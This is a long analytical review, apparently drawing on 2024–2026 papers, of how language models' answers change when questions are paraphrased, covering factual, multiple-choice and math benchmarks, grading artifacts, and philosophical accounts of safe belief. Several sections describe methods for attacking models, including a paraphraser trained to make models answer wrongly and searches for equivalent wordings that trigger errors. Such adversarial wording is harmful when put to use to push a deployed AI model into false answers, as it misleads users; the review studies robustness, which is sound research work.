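| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 25.8% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 28.3% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 36.4% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

Faulty paraphrases that the filter missed could explain part of the gap between original and strict accuracy. But a single faulty paraphrase among several rarely changes the most common verdict, so the 11.3 percent of correct answers that GPT-4.1 lost by that measure are better evidence of real instability.

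Some correct answers became abstentions rather than errors after paraphrasing. When the researchers reworded the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o declined to answer more often, and its share of correct answers fell from 19.8 to 17.4 percent while its share of incorrect answers fell from 24.4 to 19.1 percent. The published flip rates do not separate correct answers that became errors from those that became abstentions, although only the errors count against safety.

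Abstention can also make a model look stable. Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer 97 percent of the SimpleQA questions and had differing verdicts on only 5 percent. Qwen-3 1.7B, which got about 1 percent right, had differing verdicts on 47 percent because it kept switching between wrong answers and abstentions.

When Qwen-3 32B reasoned before answering, its mismatch rate fell from 13.7 to 9.5 percent on TruthfulQA but rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent on SimpleQA. Reasoning may help a model notice a popular misconception, but it is unlikely to supply an obscure date the model never learned. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers dropped answers on which the judges disagreed, and the judges agreed on fewer answers in reasoning mode.

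### Whether one right answer reveals hidden knowledge

Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as a measure of what a model knows but cannot reliably produce. They argue that a random guess at a free-text answer would almost never be right, but a model's guesses are not random. A model that knows roughly when a minor event took place may well guess the right year in one of several attempts. As researchers add paraphrases, any-wording accuracy tends to rise and strict accuracy tends to fall, so neither figure is comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

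The researchers tried to recover this hidden knowledge by asking models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but most of them also made more mistakes. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. Most of the change came from questions it had previously declined to answer, and most of its new answers to them were wrong. GPT-4.1's results support the proposal better, since its accuracy rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in errors.

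### Multiple-choice questions

A much larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model changed its answer between wordings on 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and chose three or more different options on 2 to 6 percent.

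Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, one did better and five stayed about the same. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Rewording may therefore matter little for comparing models, even though it matters for any particular answer.

The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion weights, but −0.51 among smaller models, where the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent. Six models scored 22 to 27 percent on every benchmark, as they would if they always picked the same option number. Doing so would make a model's answers perfectly consistent, whatever the question.

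The researchers suggest that the original questions were easier because models may have memorised the wording of older benchmarks. Their evidence is weak, since the relation between a benchmark's age and the number of models that did worse on the paraphrases was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because models often get a paraphrase right after getting the original wrong.

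GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for this study, and nobody checked them by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning because the number of different answers rose steadily as wordings were added, but faulty paraphrases would have the same effect. They also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments, which is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of an unfinished text.

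Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and two rewrites of each by GPT-4o. One rewrite was an ordinary paraphrase, and the other described people and things instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the descriptive versions.

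Using descriptions therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points more than ordinary rewording. This is surprising because a description can require extra knowledge, as "the author of *Frankenstein*" does. But the study is too small and its results too uneven to support firm conclusions. Its breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the descriptions, not 7.0. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the grading. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases, which it had written itself.

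### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

Average results over ordinary paraphrases do not show how easily someone could find a wording that turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. *Hallucination-R1* addresses this by training a small model to write paraphrases. The training data was about 7,000 questions from the factual benchmark SimpleQuestions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. The researchers first rewarded paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another, then rewarded only those that also made Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly.

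The paraphraser also caused errors in models that it had not trained against. The table shows how often the smaller of the study's two paraphrasers led each model to give a wrong answer to a SimpleQuestions question it had originally got right. An error counted only if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the paraphrase kept the meaning. The last column shows how many answers would have failed at least once if each of the five attempts had the same, independent chance of success.

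| Model | One paraphrase | At least one of five | At least one of five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9% | 46.4% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 71.4% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.1% | 37.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 25.3% | 40% |

If every correct GPT-5 answer had the same 9.8 percent chance of failing each paraphrase independently, 1 − (1 − 0.098)⁵, or 40 percent, would fail at least one of five. The actual figure was only 25.3 percent, so a single failure rate does not fit, and the failures must have fallen repeatedly on the same questions. The real distribution is surely more varied, but the results would look like this if 29 percent of the correct answers each failed about a third of the paraphrases and the other 71 percent never failed.

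DeepSeek-V3's failures were even more concentrated in a few questions. Its answers failed under a single paraphrase slightly more often than Qwen2.5-3B's, but far fewer of them failed at least once across five paraphrases. Two models with similar average failure rates can therefore differ greatly in how many of their answers fail at least once.

Some failures may be due to faulty paraphrases rather than the model being tested. DeepSeek-V3 determined which paraphrases earned a reward, so the paraphraser could have learned to change a question's meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 fails to detect. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3's judgements with those of two other models and of graduate students, but they used TruthfulQA paraphrases in general, not just those that had caused errors. Faulty paraphrases are probably more common among those that caused errors, because changing a question's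 meaning is an easy way to change its answer.

Paraphrases that changed the question could account for most of the cases in which GPT-5's correct answers failed with a single paraphrase. Only 6.2 percent of its correct answers failed this way. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 accepted about 4.5 percentage points more of the larger paraphraser's rewordings than the students did, and that difference may reflect altered questions that DeepSeek-V3 missed. The estimate is rough because the students judged only a small sample.

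The explanation works less well for weaker models. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, the larger trained paraphraser turned 45.5 percent of its correct answers into incorrect ones at the first attempt. Qwen2.5-32B, which had the same instructions but no training against the judge, did so for 41.8 percent. Since the untrained paraphraser did nearly as well, most of these failures cannot come from tricks the trained one learned.

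The test is harsher than ordinary use because its instructions specify "confusing stylistic patterns", including double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Few people would ask for a fact that way, so some of these wordings are not close cases even if they keep the meaning exactly.

A model can learn to handle such wordings better. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases paired with the right answers, its strict accuracy on SimpleQuestions rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent. The model became more reliable, but its any-wording accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording, fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. Some of the gain in strict accuracy may come from learning the benchmark's answer format, since all the training questions came from SimpleQuestions.

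GPT-5, the strongest model in these studies, came out in August 2025. It failed far less often than the older and smaller models, so models from late 2026 may well be even more consistent under paraphrase.

### How much of the change comes from grading

All of these results depend on how the answers were graded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid grading causes much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

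Programs often grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities of the option labels instead of checking the full reply. This can go wrong when a prompt changes the labels from letters to numbers, or leads the model to begin with "The answer is". For free-text answers, some programs count the words shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years", the reply gets half the marks. Either way, the score can change with the prompt even though the model answers correctly every time.

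Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, grading the answers first by the usual rigid method and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judge. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 among four open models.

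Two further results support the objection. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the program already recognised equivalent expressions and its scores were about as stable as the judge's, so the problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. The judge also removed most of the variation for two older models. With Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, so the improvement did not come from newer models being steadier.

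The objection applies to some of the studies above more than others. ParaRel required exact words, and *Hallucination-R1* graded one of its three benchmarks, PopQA, by exact match. Lunardi and colleagues read only the most probable token, but they kept the answer format fixed while the question changed, so misreadings should mostly have affected all wordings alike. Faghih and colleagues used LLM judges and still found that many verdicts changed.

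The objection's main weakness is that it rests on averages. A steady average can hide many changes in individual answers, as the example with four questions showed, and the researchers' own data contain such changes. They asked three students to grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. The table shows how often the answers to a question all received the same verdict.

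| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Overall, the verdict on 27 percent of questions depended on the template, even with people doing the grading. Hua and colleagues present the other 73 percent as evidence that templates hardly matter. On ARC-Challenge, one question in seven changed verdict, even though Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

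Grading mistakes may account for some of these changes. If graders mismarked 1 percent of answers, with each error independent of the others, about 11 percent of questions would get inconsistent marks across 12 templates. The students took a majority vote, which reduces such errors, but they agreed less on some benchmarks, especially NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories.

The study also provides little evidence about paraphrased questions, because its templates changed the instructions but not the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the introduction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. For SimpleQA, all but one template only added a sentence before the question, such as a request to think like a detective.

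The verdict on GPT-4.1-mini's answers still changed for six of 50 SimpleQA questions (12 percent) when an irrelevant opening sentence was added. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model got 14.1 percent of SimpleQA questions right in some paraphrases but not in all. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the first figure comes from such a small sample. If the similarity holds up in larger samples, an irrelevant opening sentence can disturb a model's factual answers about as much as rewording the question.

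## How answers to reasoning problems change under paraphrase

A model answers a factual question using information from its training, but it works out the answer to a word problem mostly from information in the text. Rewording a premise can therefore change the calculation, even if the new version reads much like the old one.

One example in *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Jenna has 4 roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and they divide it equally; the task is to find how much each roommate pays per year. The official answer is $240, because five people share $1,200. GPT-3.5 answered $300 in 80 percent of its attempts, which is right if only the four roommates pay. When a paraphrase said that Jenna shares an apartment with 4 other people, the model's most common answer became $240. The paraphrase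 removed an ambiguity, so the model may have reasoned soundly both times.

In another problem, Howie buys 2 cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and his 25 classmates, for a total of 54. The paraphrase left out the 2, and GPT-3.5's most common answer became 27, or one each. The paraphrase is a different problem, though Zhou and colleagues list it as a case where rewording hurt the model's performance.

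### Paraphrases and new problems

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 40 times in its original wording and 40 times in a paraphrase. The share of correct attempts rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7 percent of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13 percent. GPT-3.5 also wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers don't report checking that these kept the original meaning, so faults like the one in the cupcake problem probably account for some of the falls.

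A paraphrase can also solve part of the problem for the model. *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve kinds of rewording on competition problems. Breaking problems into steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on counting and probability from 14.0 to 23.7 percent. Recasting problems as metaphors lowered its accuracy on algebra from 43.0 to 19.9 percent.

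The researchers then picked the five kinds of rewording that suited Llama 3.1 8B best and gave several models the reworded problems without the originals. Llama's accuracy rose from 35.4 to 42.8 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 67.1 to 64.7 percent and Qwen2.5 72B's from 77.2 to 73.2 percent. Llama's gain comes partly from the selection, since the researchers had chosen the kinds using its results on the same problems.

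Other tests change more than the wording. The best known is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released in 2024. According to *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025), it gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers, and some versions add reasoning steps. Other versions add an irrelevant clause, and Faghih and colleagues report that such changes could cause large swings in performance.

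Changing the numbers in a problem makes it a different question, so a wrong answer to the new version does not make the original answer unsafe. Adding an irrelevant clause leaves the right answer unchanged, but the model has to identify the clause as irrelevant, so this is a case of added context.

Newer models lose less accuracy when the names and numbers in a problem change. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

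Kirtane and colleagues kept the numbers and changed the names, settings and variables in 130 high-school and competition problems. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 96.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1 to 96.4 percent. Of the 29 open models, 24 did worse on the new versions, by up to 11.5 points.

The researchers checked these versions by hand, but the example they print seems to contain a mistake. In the original, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs, and the ratio of their pay would be the same if the first took on 4x more dogs or if x of the second's dogs went to the first. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x is 5. In the new version, the ratio is between Alice's 16 first editions and Bob's 12 signed copies. If Bob gives Alice y signed copies, she still has 16 first editions. Read literally, the problem gives (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), so y is 8. The expected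 answer is still 5, so a model that answers 8 would be marked wrong.

Turning a story into an equation changes a problem more than rewording it does. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) did this with algebra problems in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* and gave both forms to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy differed between the forms, though the average gaps were modest. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours in all. "How far did he go?" could mean the distance each way, about 15.7 miles, or the whole trip, about 31.3. The matching equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives only the first answer. Even without the ambiguity, a reader has to do some of the mathematics to see that the story and the equation match, so they are not paraphrases in the sense needed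 here.

### Results with filtered paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues used problems that are closer to true paraphrases, because each had to pass their filter. They tested models on 989 problems from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They also ran the Qwen-3 models in a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy |
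|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH-500* | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 58.9% | 55.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning | 90.3% | 86.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, reasoning | 100.0% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 92.5% | 87.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning | 100.0% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| *GSM8K* | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 22.2% |
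| Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning | 84.0% | 78.4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B, reasoning | 95.9% | 91.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning | 95.4% | 90.5% | 71.1% |

The strict figures are uncertain because the paper also gives a second, higher set, in which GPT-4.1's strict accuracy is 88.1 percent on MATH-500 and 87.2 percent on GSM8K.

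The higher GSM8K figure, 87.2 percent, doesn't fit the paper's other results. GPT-4.1 was right in most wordings for 93.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. If it had been right in every wording for 87.2 percent, it would have been right in at least half the wordings for another 6.4 percent. Its average accuracy would then be at least 87.2 plus half of 6.4, or 90.4 percent, but the paper reports 89.7. The lower figures in the table are therefore more believable, at least for GSM8K.

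Written-out reasoning helped every Qwen-3 model in the table, most of all on MATH-500. Qwen-3 8B's strict accuracy there rose from 75.5 to 94.2 percent, mostly because the model solved more problems in their original wording. The gap between its original and strict accuracy was just under 6 points in both modes. For Qwen-3 32B, however, the gap shrank from 15.8 to 6.4 points.

The comparison may make reasoning look slightly better than it is. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the MATH-500 results cover 129 problems without reasoning but only 113 with it, and the problems missing from the reasoning results may have been harder.

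Strict accuracy is much lower on GSM8K, which is odd because its problems are easier. GPT-4.1 did almost equally well on the original wordings of both benchmarks, but its strict accuracy was 14.6 points lower on GSM8K. A difference in the number of paraphrases per problem could explain some of this gap. GSM8K may also have more faulty paraphrases, since school problems tell everyday stories, and rewording a story can easily drop or blur a condition.

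### A similar drop for nearly every model

Paraphrasing also lowered average accuracy on GSM8K in all 20 combinations of model and mode that Faghih and colleagues list. Accuracy on the original problems ranged from 62.7 to 95.9 percent. The drop was 3.3 points for GPT-3.5 and between 4.3 and 6.4 points for all the others, weak or strong.

Random instability would not produce such a drop, because a model that failed on some wordings by chance would fail just as often on the original ones, and the two averages would be about equal. So either the originals are easier than the paraphrases or something is wrong with the paraphrases.

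Neither memorisation of the originals nor awkward wording in the paraphrases would predict such similar drops across models, though either might make the originals easier. Models differ in what they have memorised, and awkward wording should affect weak models more than strong ones.

Faulty paraphrases would affect all models. Suppose that a share f of the wordings has a different correct answer from the original, and that a model solves a share a of the problems. A program that expects the original answer will then wrongly fail the model on about this share of wordings:

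drop ≈ f × a

The table compares the actual drops with those this formula predicts if f is 5 percent.

| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, reasoning | 95.9% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning | 84.0% | 4.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

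Faulty paraphrases could therefore explain the whole drop for the two strongest models here and well over half of it for the others. The rest could come from difficulty with the new wordings. The formula also explains why Qwen-3 0.6B lost more points when it reasoned. It solved more problems that way, so it had more correct answers to lose to faulty paraphrases.

A value of 5 percent for f is plausible. Human annotators disagreed with the filter on 7.6 percent of the GSM8K pairs they checked, so f would be about 5 percent if two-thirds of those pairs had a different correct answer.

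This conclusion is an inference from the figures Faghih and colleagues published. They do not draw it themselves, but their stricter checks do not rule it out. For those checks, they tabulate only results based on the most common verdict for each problem, which one or two faulty wordings rarely change. They show average accuracy only on a graph and say that the overall pattern stayed the same.

The exact averages would largely settle whether faulty paraphrases caused the drop. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge cut disagreement with the annotators to about 2.3 percent, so if faulty paraphrases were the cause, the drop should shrink from almost 5 points to about 2 or less for the strongest models.

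### Using other models to find faulty paraphrases

Another way to test the explanation is to see whether different models fail on the same wordings. Thomas and Thomas (2026) use this idea in *FormInv* to find faulty paraphrases. They flag a paraphrase as probably faulty if at least six of nine models judge the theorem correctly in its original wording but fail on that paraphrase.

Researchers tested a rule for discarding faulty paraphrases on true-or-false questions about theorems, which GPT-4o had paraphrased. They audited 15 paraphrases from one group and found that GPT-4o had changed the meaning of 7 by adding "if and only if" to a theorem that holds in only one direction. The rule caught all 7. In MathCheck, a published benchmark, the same approach found 4 faulty paraphrases in 129 groups of problems, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. However, the rule can also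 discard a genuine paraphrase that most models find hard, which would make the models look more stable than they are.

Even after this filtering, some models changed many of their answers. The researchers looked at 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one paraphrase wrong for 4.7 percent of these theorems, compared with 41.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Faulty paraphrases can't explain such a large difference, because both models saw the same wordings.

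Chance doesn't explain why answers change under paraphrase. When the researchers sampled eight answers per wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one paraphrase wrong in at least six of the eight answers for 35.4 percent of the theorems it knew.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other non-reasoning models had to answer "true" or "false" without writing out any working. Reasoning models could work through the question first, but they still made errors when theorems were paraphrased. DeepSeek R1 misjudged paraphrases of 18.4 percent of the theorems it had judged correctly, and o4-mini 10.0 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a non-reasoning model in this test. On a harder set of theorems, however, the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine models.

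*MathAdv* (2026) doesn't use automatic paraphrasing; experts rewrote its theorems by hand. Most models solved the original but failed the equivalent version more often than the reverse, though the numbers were small. Some tasks require a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model that can't find a valid proof in Lean hasn't proved anything false, so its failure counts against adherence but not, by itself, against safety.

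### When a worked-out answer is safe

The facts in a word problem determine its right answer, so the only useful kind of safety here is safety relative to a question, which means that the model could not easily have answered the question wrongly. How well an answer meets that condition depends on how the model reached it.

A model that derives an answer by sound reasoning is more likely to give the same answer under paraphrase than one that relies on recall. If a model understands that five people are sharing twelve $100 bills equally, it will reach $240 each by the same reasoning from any clear wording. But a model can't derive "Canberra" from a question about Australia's capital, so it depends on the wording to bring up the right association.

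There is some evidence that models process mathematics problems more consistently than factual questions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, compared models' hidden states while varying the wording, format, context and language of questions. They scaled each shift in hidden states by the typical distance between different questions of the same type. By this measure, the hidden states of all 16 models shifted less on mathematics than on facts.

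Shi and colleagues measured the hidden state just before the model began its answer, so their result describes how models process a problem, not how they solve it. Gemma 3 1B was more stable across paraphrases of mathematics problems than several of the larger models, yet it solved only 2.2 percent of the problems.

A correct answer that a model derives by luck is less stable under paraphrase than one it recalls well. Suppose a school is 10 miles away, and the question is how far a bus travels to get there and back. A model that misreads the distance as 20 miles and then leaves out the return journey will correctly answer 20. A paraphrase that stresses the return journey might prevent the second mistake but not the first, and the model would then answer 40.

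Paraphrasing a problem doesn't always reveal that a model reached the right answer by a wrong method. If a problem asks how many pens there are in two boxes of two, a model that adds the numbers instead of multiplying them will answer 4 however the problem is worded. Only changing the numbers would expose the mistake.

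## How many failures, and of what kind, make a belief unsafe

A model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another has plainly been wrong once. It takes an argument to show that the wrong answer also counts against the right one:

1. A correct answer to a question is safe only if, in all close cases in which the model answers that question by the same method, it does not come to believe a false answer.
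2. A case in which the user typed a certain paraphrase instead is a close case.
3. The model would have used the same method to answer the paraphrase.
4. In answering the paraphrase, the model would have come to believe a false answer.
5. Therefore, the model's correct answer was not safe.

If knowledge requires safety and the model's belief was unsafe, then the model did not know the answer. Most safety theorists accept that knowledge requires safety, but Bogardus (2012) rejects it in *Knowledge Under Threat*, offering a counterexample in which someone knows something without believing it safely.

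Premise 2 holds for most natural paraphrases, and whether premise 3 holds depends on what counts as a method, which the next section discusses. Premise 1 may be too strict in requiring success in *all* close cases. Premise 4 is false if the model abstained.

### All close cases, or most of them

Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, compares three versions of the safety condition. Applied to a model's answers, they are:

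- Strong: the model believes no false answer in any close case.
- Weak: the model believes no false answer in most close cases.
- Weighted: the model believes no false answer in any *very* close case, or in most close cases.

Premise 1 is the strong version, under which one failed paraphrase is enough to make a belief unsafe. Sosa's 1999 formula was also strong, but Zhao reports that by 2015 Sosa preferred the weak version. In 2005 Pritchard wrote of "nearly all, if not all" nearby worlds, which is stricter than "most", and he later adopted the weighted version.

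Philosophers disagree because two kinds of example support opposite answers. In one kind, a ticket-holder concludes from the odds alone that she has lost the lottery. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) calls her Lottie and compares her with Luttie, who reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Intuitively, only Luttie knows she has lost, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. Lottie's belief is true in almost every close case, so the weak version can't explain why she doesn't know.

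The other example is Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed. He seems to know that the bag is now in the basement. But there may be a few close cases in which the bag snags on the way down, and if there are, the strong version implies that he doesn't know.

Pritchard's solution is that we tolerate less risk of error the closer the error is. Lottie would be wrong if just a few balls fell differently. Luttie would be wrong only if someone at the newspaper mistyped the result and several careful colleagues missed the mistake. Ernie's case depends on the chute. If it had a flaw on which every bag very nearly snagged, the error would be as close as Lottie's, and Pritchard says that Ernie, like Lottie, would not know.

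On the weighted version, it matters which paraphrase the model fails. Suppose a user hesitates between "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What's Australia's capital?" If the model gets one of these wrong, the error is about as close as an error can be. A failure on a wording that few people would think of is a more remote error, so it counts less against the safety of the belief.

Zhao objects that closeness doesn't explain why Lottie lacks knowledge. Suppose her numbers include 13 and, after she forms her belief, a chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it is too big to fit through the machine. She could now win only if someone noticed and repaired the fault before the draw. Her belief is therefore now safe by the weighted version, but she has learned nothing and still doesn't seem to know that she will lose. *Safety lotteries and failures of the imagination* makes a similar point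 with a lottery in which any other result would require a very different world.

These are cases of safe belief without knowledge, so they don't refute an argument from unsafe belief to lack of knowledge. Zhao also objects that Pritchard judges closeness by intuition and offers no principled measure, and this objection is more of a problem for paraphrase tests. If a model fails one paraphrase in twenty, its critics can call the failed wording very close and its defenders can call it merely close.

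The weak version avoids this dispute but is too lenient if we take "most" literally. A model that answered "Sydney" to four out of ten equally close wordings could still count as knowing that Australia's capital is Canberra. "Nearly all" is more plausible, but it needs a threshold, and that choice could decide whether a model counts as knowing something.

### Possibility and probability

A threshold would turn safety into a low probability of error, which Williamson wants to avoid. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson 2009) describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on whether an error occurs in any close case, not on how probable the error is.

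Part of Williamson's reason is how we reason about safety in ordinary life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments that seem valid:

- She was shot. Therefore, she was not safe from being shot.
- She was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else. Therefore, she was safe from being shot.

If "safe" meant "at small risk", neither argument would be valid, because people at small risk of being shot are sometimes shot, and several small risks can add up to a large one. Both arguments are valid if "safe" means that she is not shot in any close case, provided the actual case counts as close to itself.

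The same reasoning applies to wordings. Suppose users choose among 20 wordings equally often, and a model gives a false answer to 19 of them. The risk that a user gets a false answer through any particular wording is at most 5 percent. If a 5 percent risk counted as safe, the answer would be safe from error through each wording taken separately, even though 95 percent of users would get a false answer.

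Williamson also wants to explain how we can extend our knowledge by combining things we know. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of error. The chance that all the answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If safety meant low risk, every answer could be safe while their conjunction was very unsafe. On Williamson's account, the conjunction is safe if each answer is safe and the belief in the conjunction rests on those answers.

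It is difficult to say which improbable errors are close. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio write in *Knowledge and Objective Chance* that quantum mechanics gives a falling marble a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If every outcome with some chance of happening counted as close, nobody could know that a dropped marble would land. Safety theorists therefore have to say that some possible outcomes are not close.

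Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think it natural to say that an outcome with a high chance is close, since a washing machine that is likely to break down could easily break down. But if enough people drop marbles, it becomes very likely that at least one marble will pass through the floor. A case in which one of these people is wrong is then close, so they can't all know that their own marble will land. Yet it seems absurd that what one person knows about a marble should depend on how many other people are dropping marbles.

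The same puzzle arises for a popular model. Suppose a million users are about to ask it a question, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a wording that it gets wrong. The chance that at least one of them gets a false answer is over 99.99 percent. By the high-chance principle, there is a close case in which this happens, so at least one of the model's million answers is unsafe. Nothing distinguishes that answer from the others. But if only one of these users had asked, we would have had no reason under the principle to call the answer unsafe.

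Williamson responds by denying that safety corresponds to chance in any simple way. *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* appeals to the everyday judgement that we know things about the future despite a small chance of error. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022), however, argues that explaining knowledge in terms of possibility has no advantage over explaining it in terms of probability.

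Sampling paraphrases estimates how often a model fails, but on Williamson's view a failure rate above zero doesn't settle whether an answer is safe. Even a rare failure may be on a close wording, or the failures may instead all be on wordings that nobody could easily have typed. Researchers therefore have to check whether each failed wording is close. If one is, the answer was unsafe, but finding none doesn't show that it was safe.

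### Wordings that take a search to find

If a single close failure makes a belief unsafe, the quickest way to find one is to look for it deliberately. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly and searched for equivalent wordings that caused errors. They expected such wordings to be rare and hard to find. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) report that such wordings made GPT-5-mini's answers up to 50 percent less faithful to a supplied text. By contrast, Faghih and colleagues used paraphrases that nobody had selected for causing errors.

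A user might easily have asked a question in words that a computer found only after a long search. The length of the search shows how rare failures are among the wordings tried, but a rare outcome can still be a close possibility, as a lottery win is. The Philosophers' Magazine explains an "easy" possibility as one that would require very little about the actual world to change. A long search may end with a plain sentence that the user might have typed after a moment's hesitation.

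Rarity is also a poor guide to distance because a long question can be phrased naturally in so many ways that each wording is rare, including the one the user chose. If rare wordings were always distant, hardly any paraphrase of a long question would be close, and nearly every correct answer would pass the test.

A sentence full of double negatives and archaic words is different, because an ordinary user would need some unusual purpose to type it. *Safety*, a chapter in a book on conditions for knowledge, makes a distinction that helps here. It discusses Juan Comesaña's story of a Halloween party at Andy's house, which is down the left road. Judy stands at the crossroads and directs guests left. Andy wants to keep Michael away, so if Judy sees Michael, she will send him left too and then have the party moved to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael,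 decides against it, and gets correct directions.

Comesaña thinks that this guest knows where the party is, even though the belief could easily have been false. *Safety* replies that the guest decided against the disguise for reasons, so there is no close case in which the guest wears it. If the guest had tossed a coin instead, wearing the disguise would still be a close case and the guest would not know. Similarly, someone who words questions plainly because they want a clear answer could not easily have typed the archaic sentence. But if they choose between two plain sentences on a whim, they could easily have typed either, so both cases are close.

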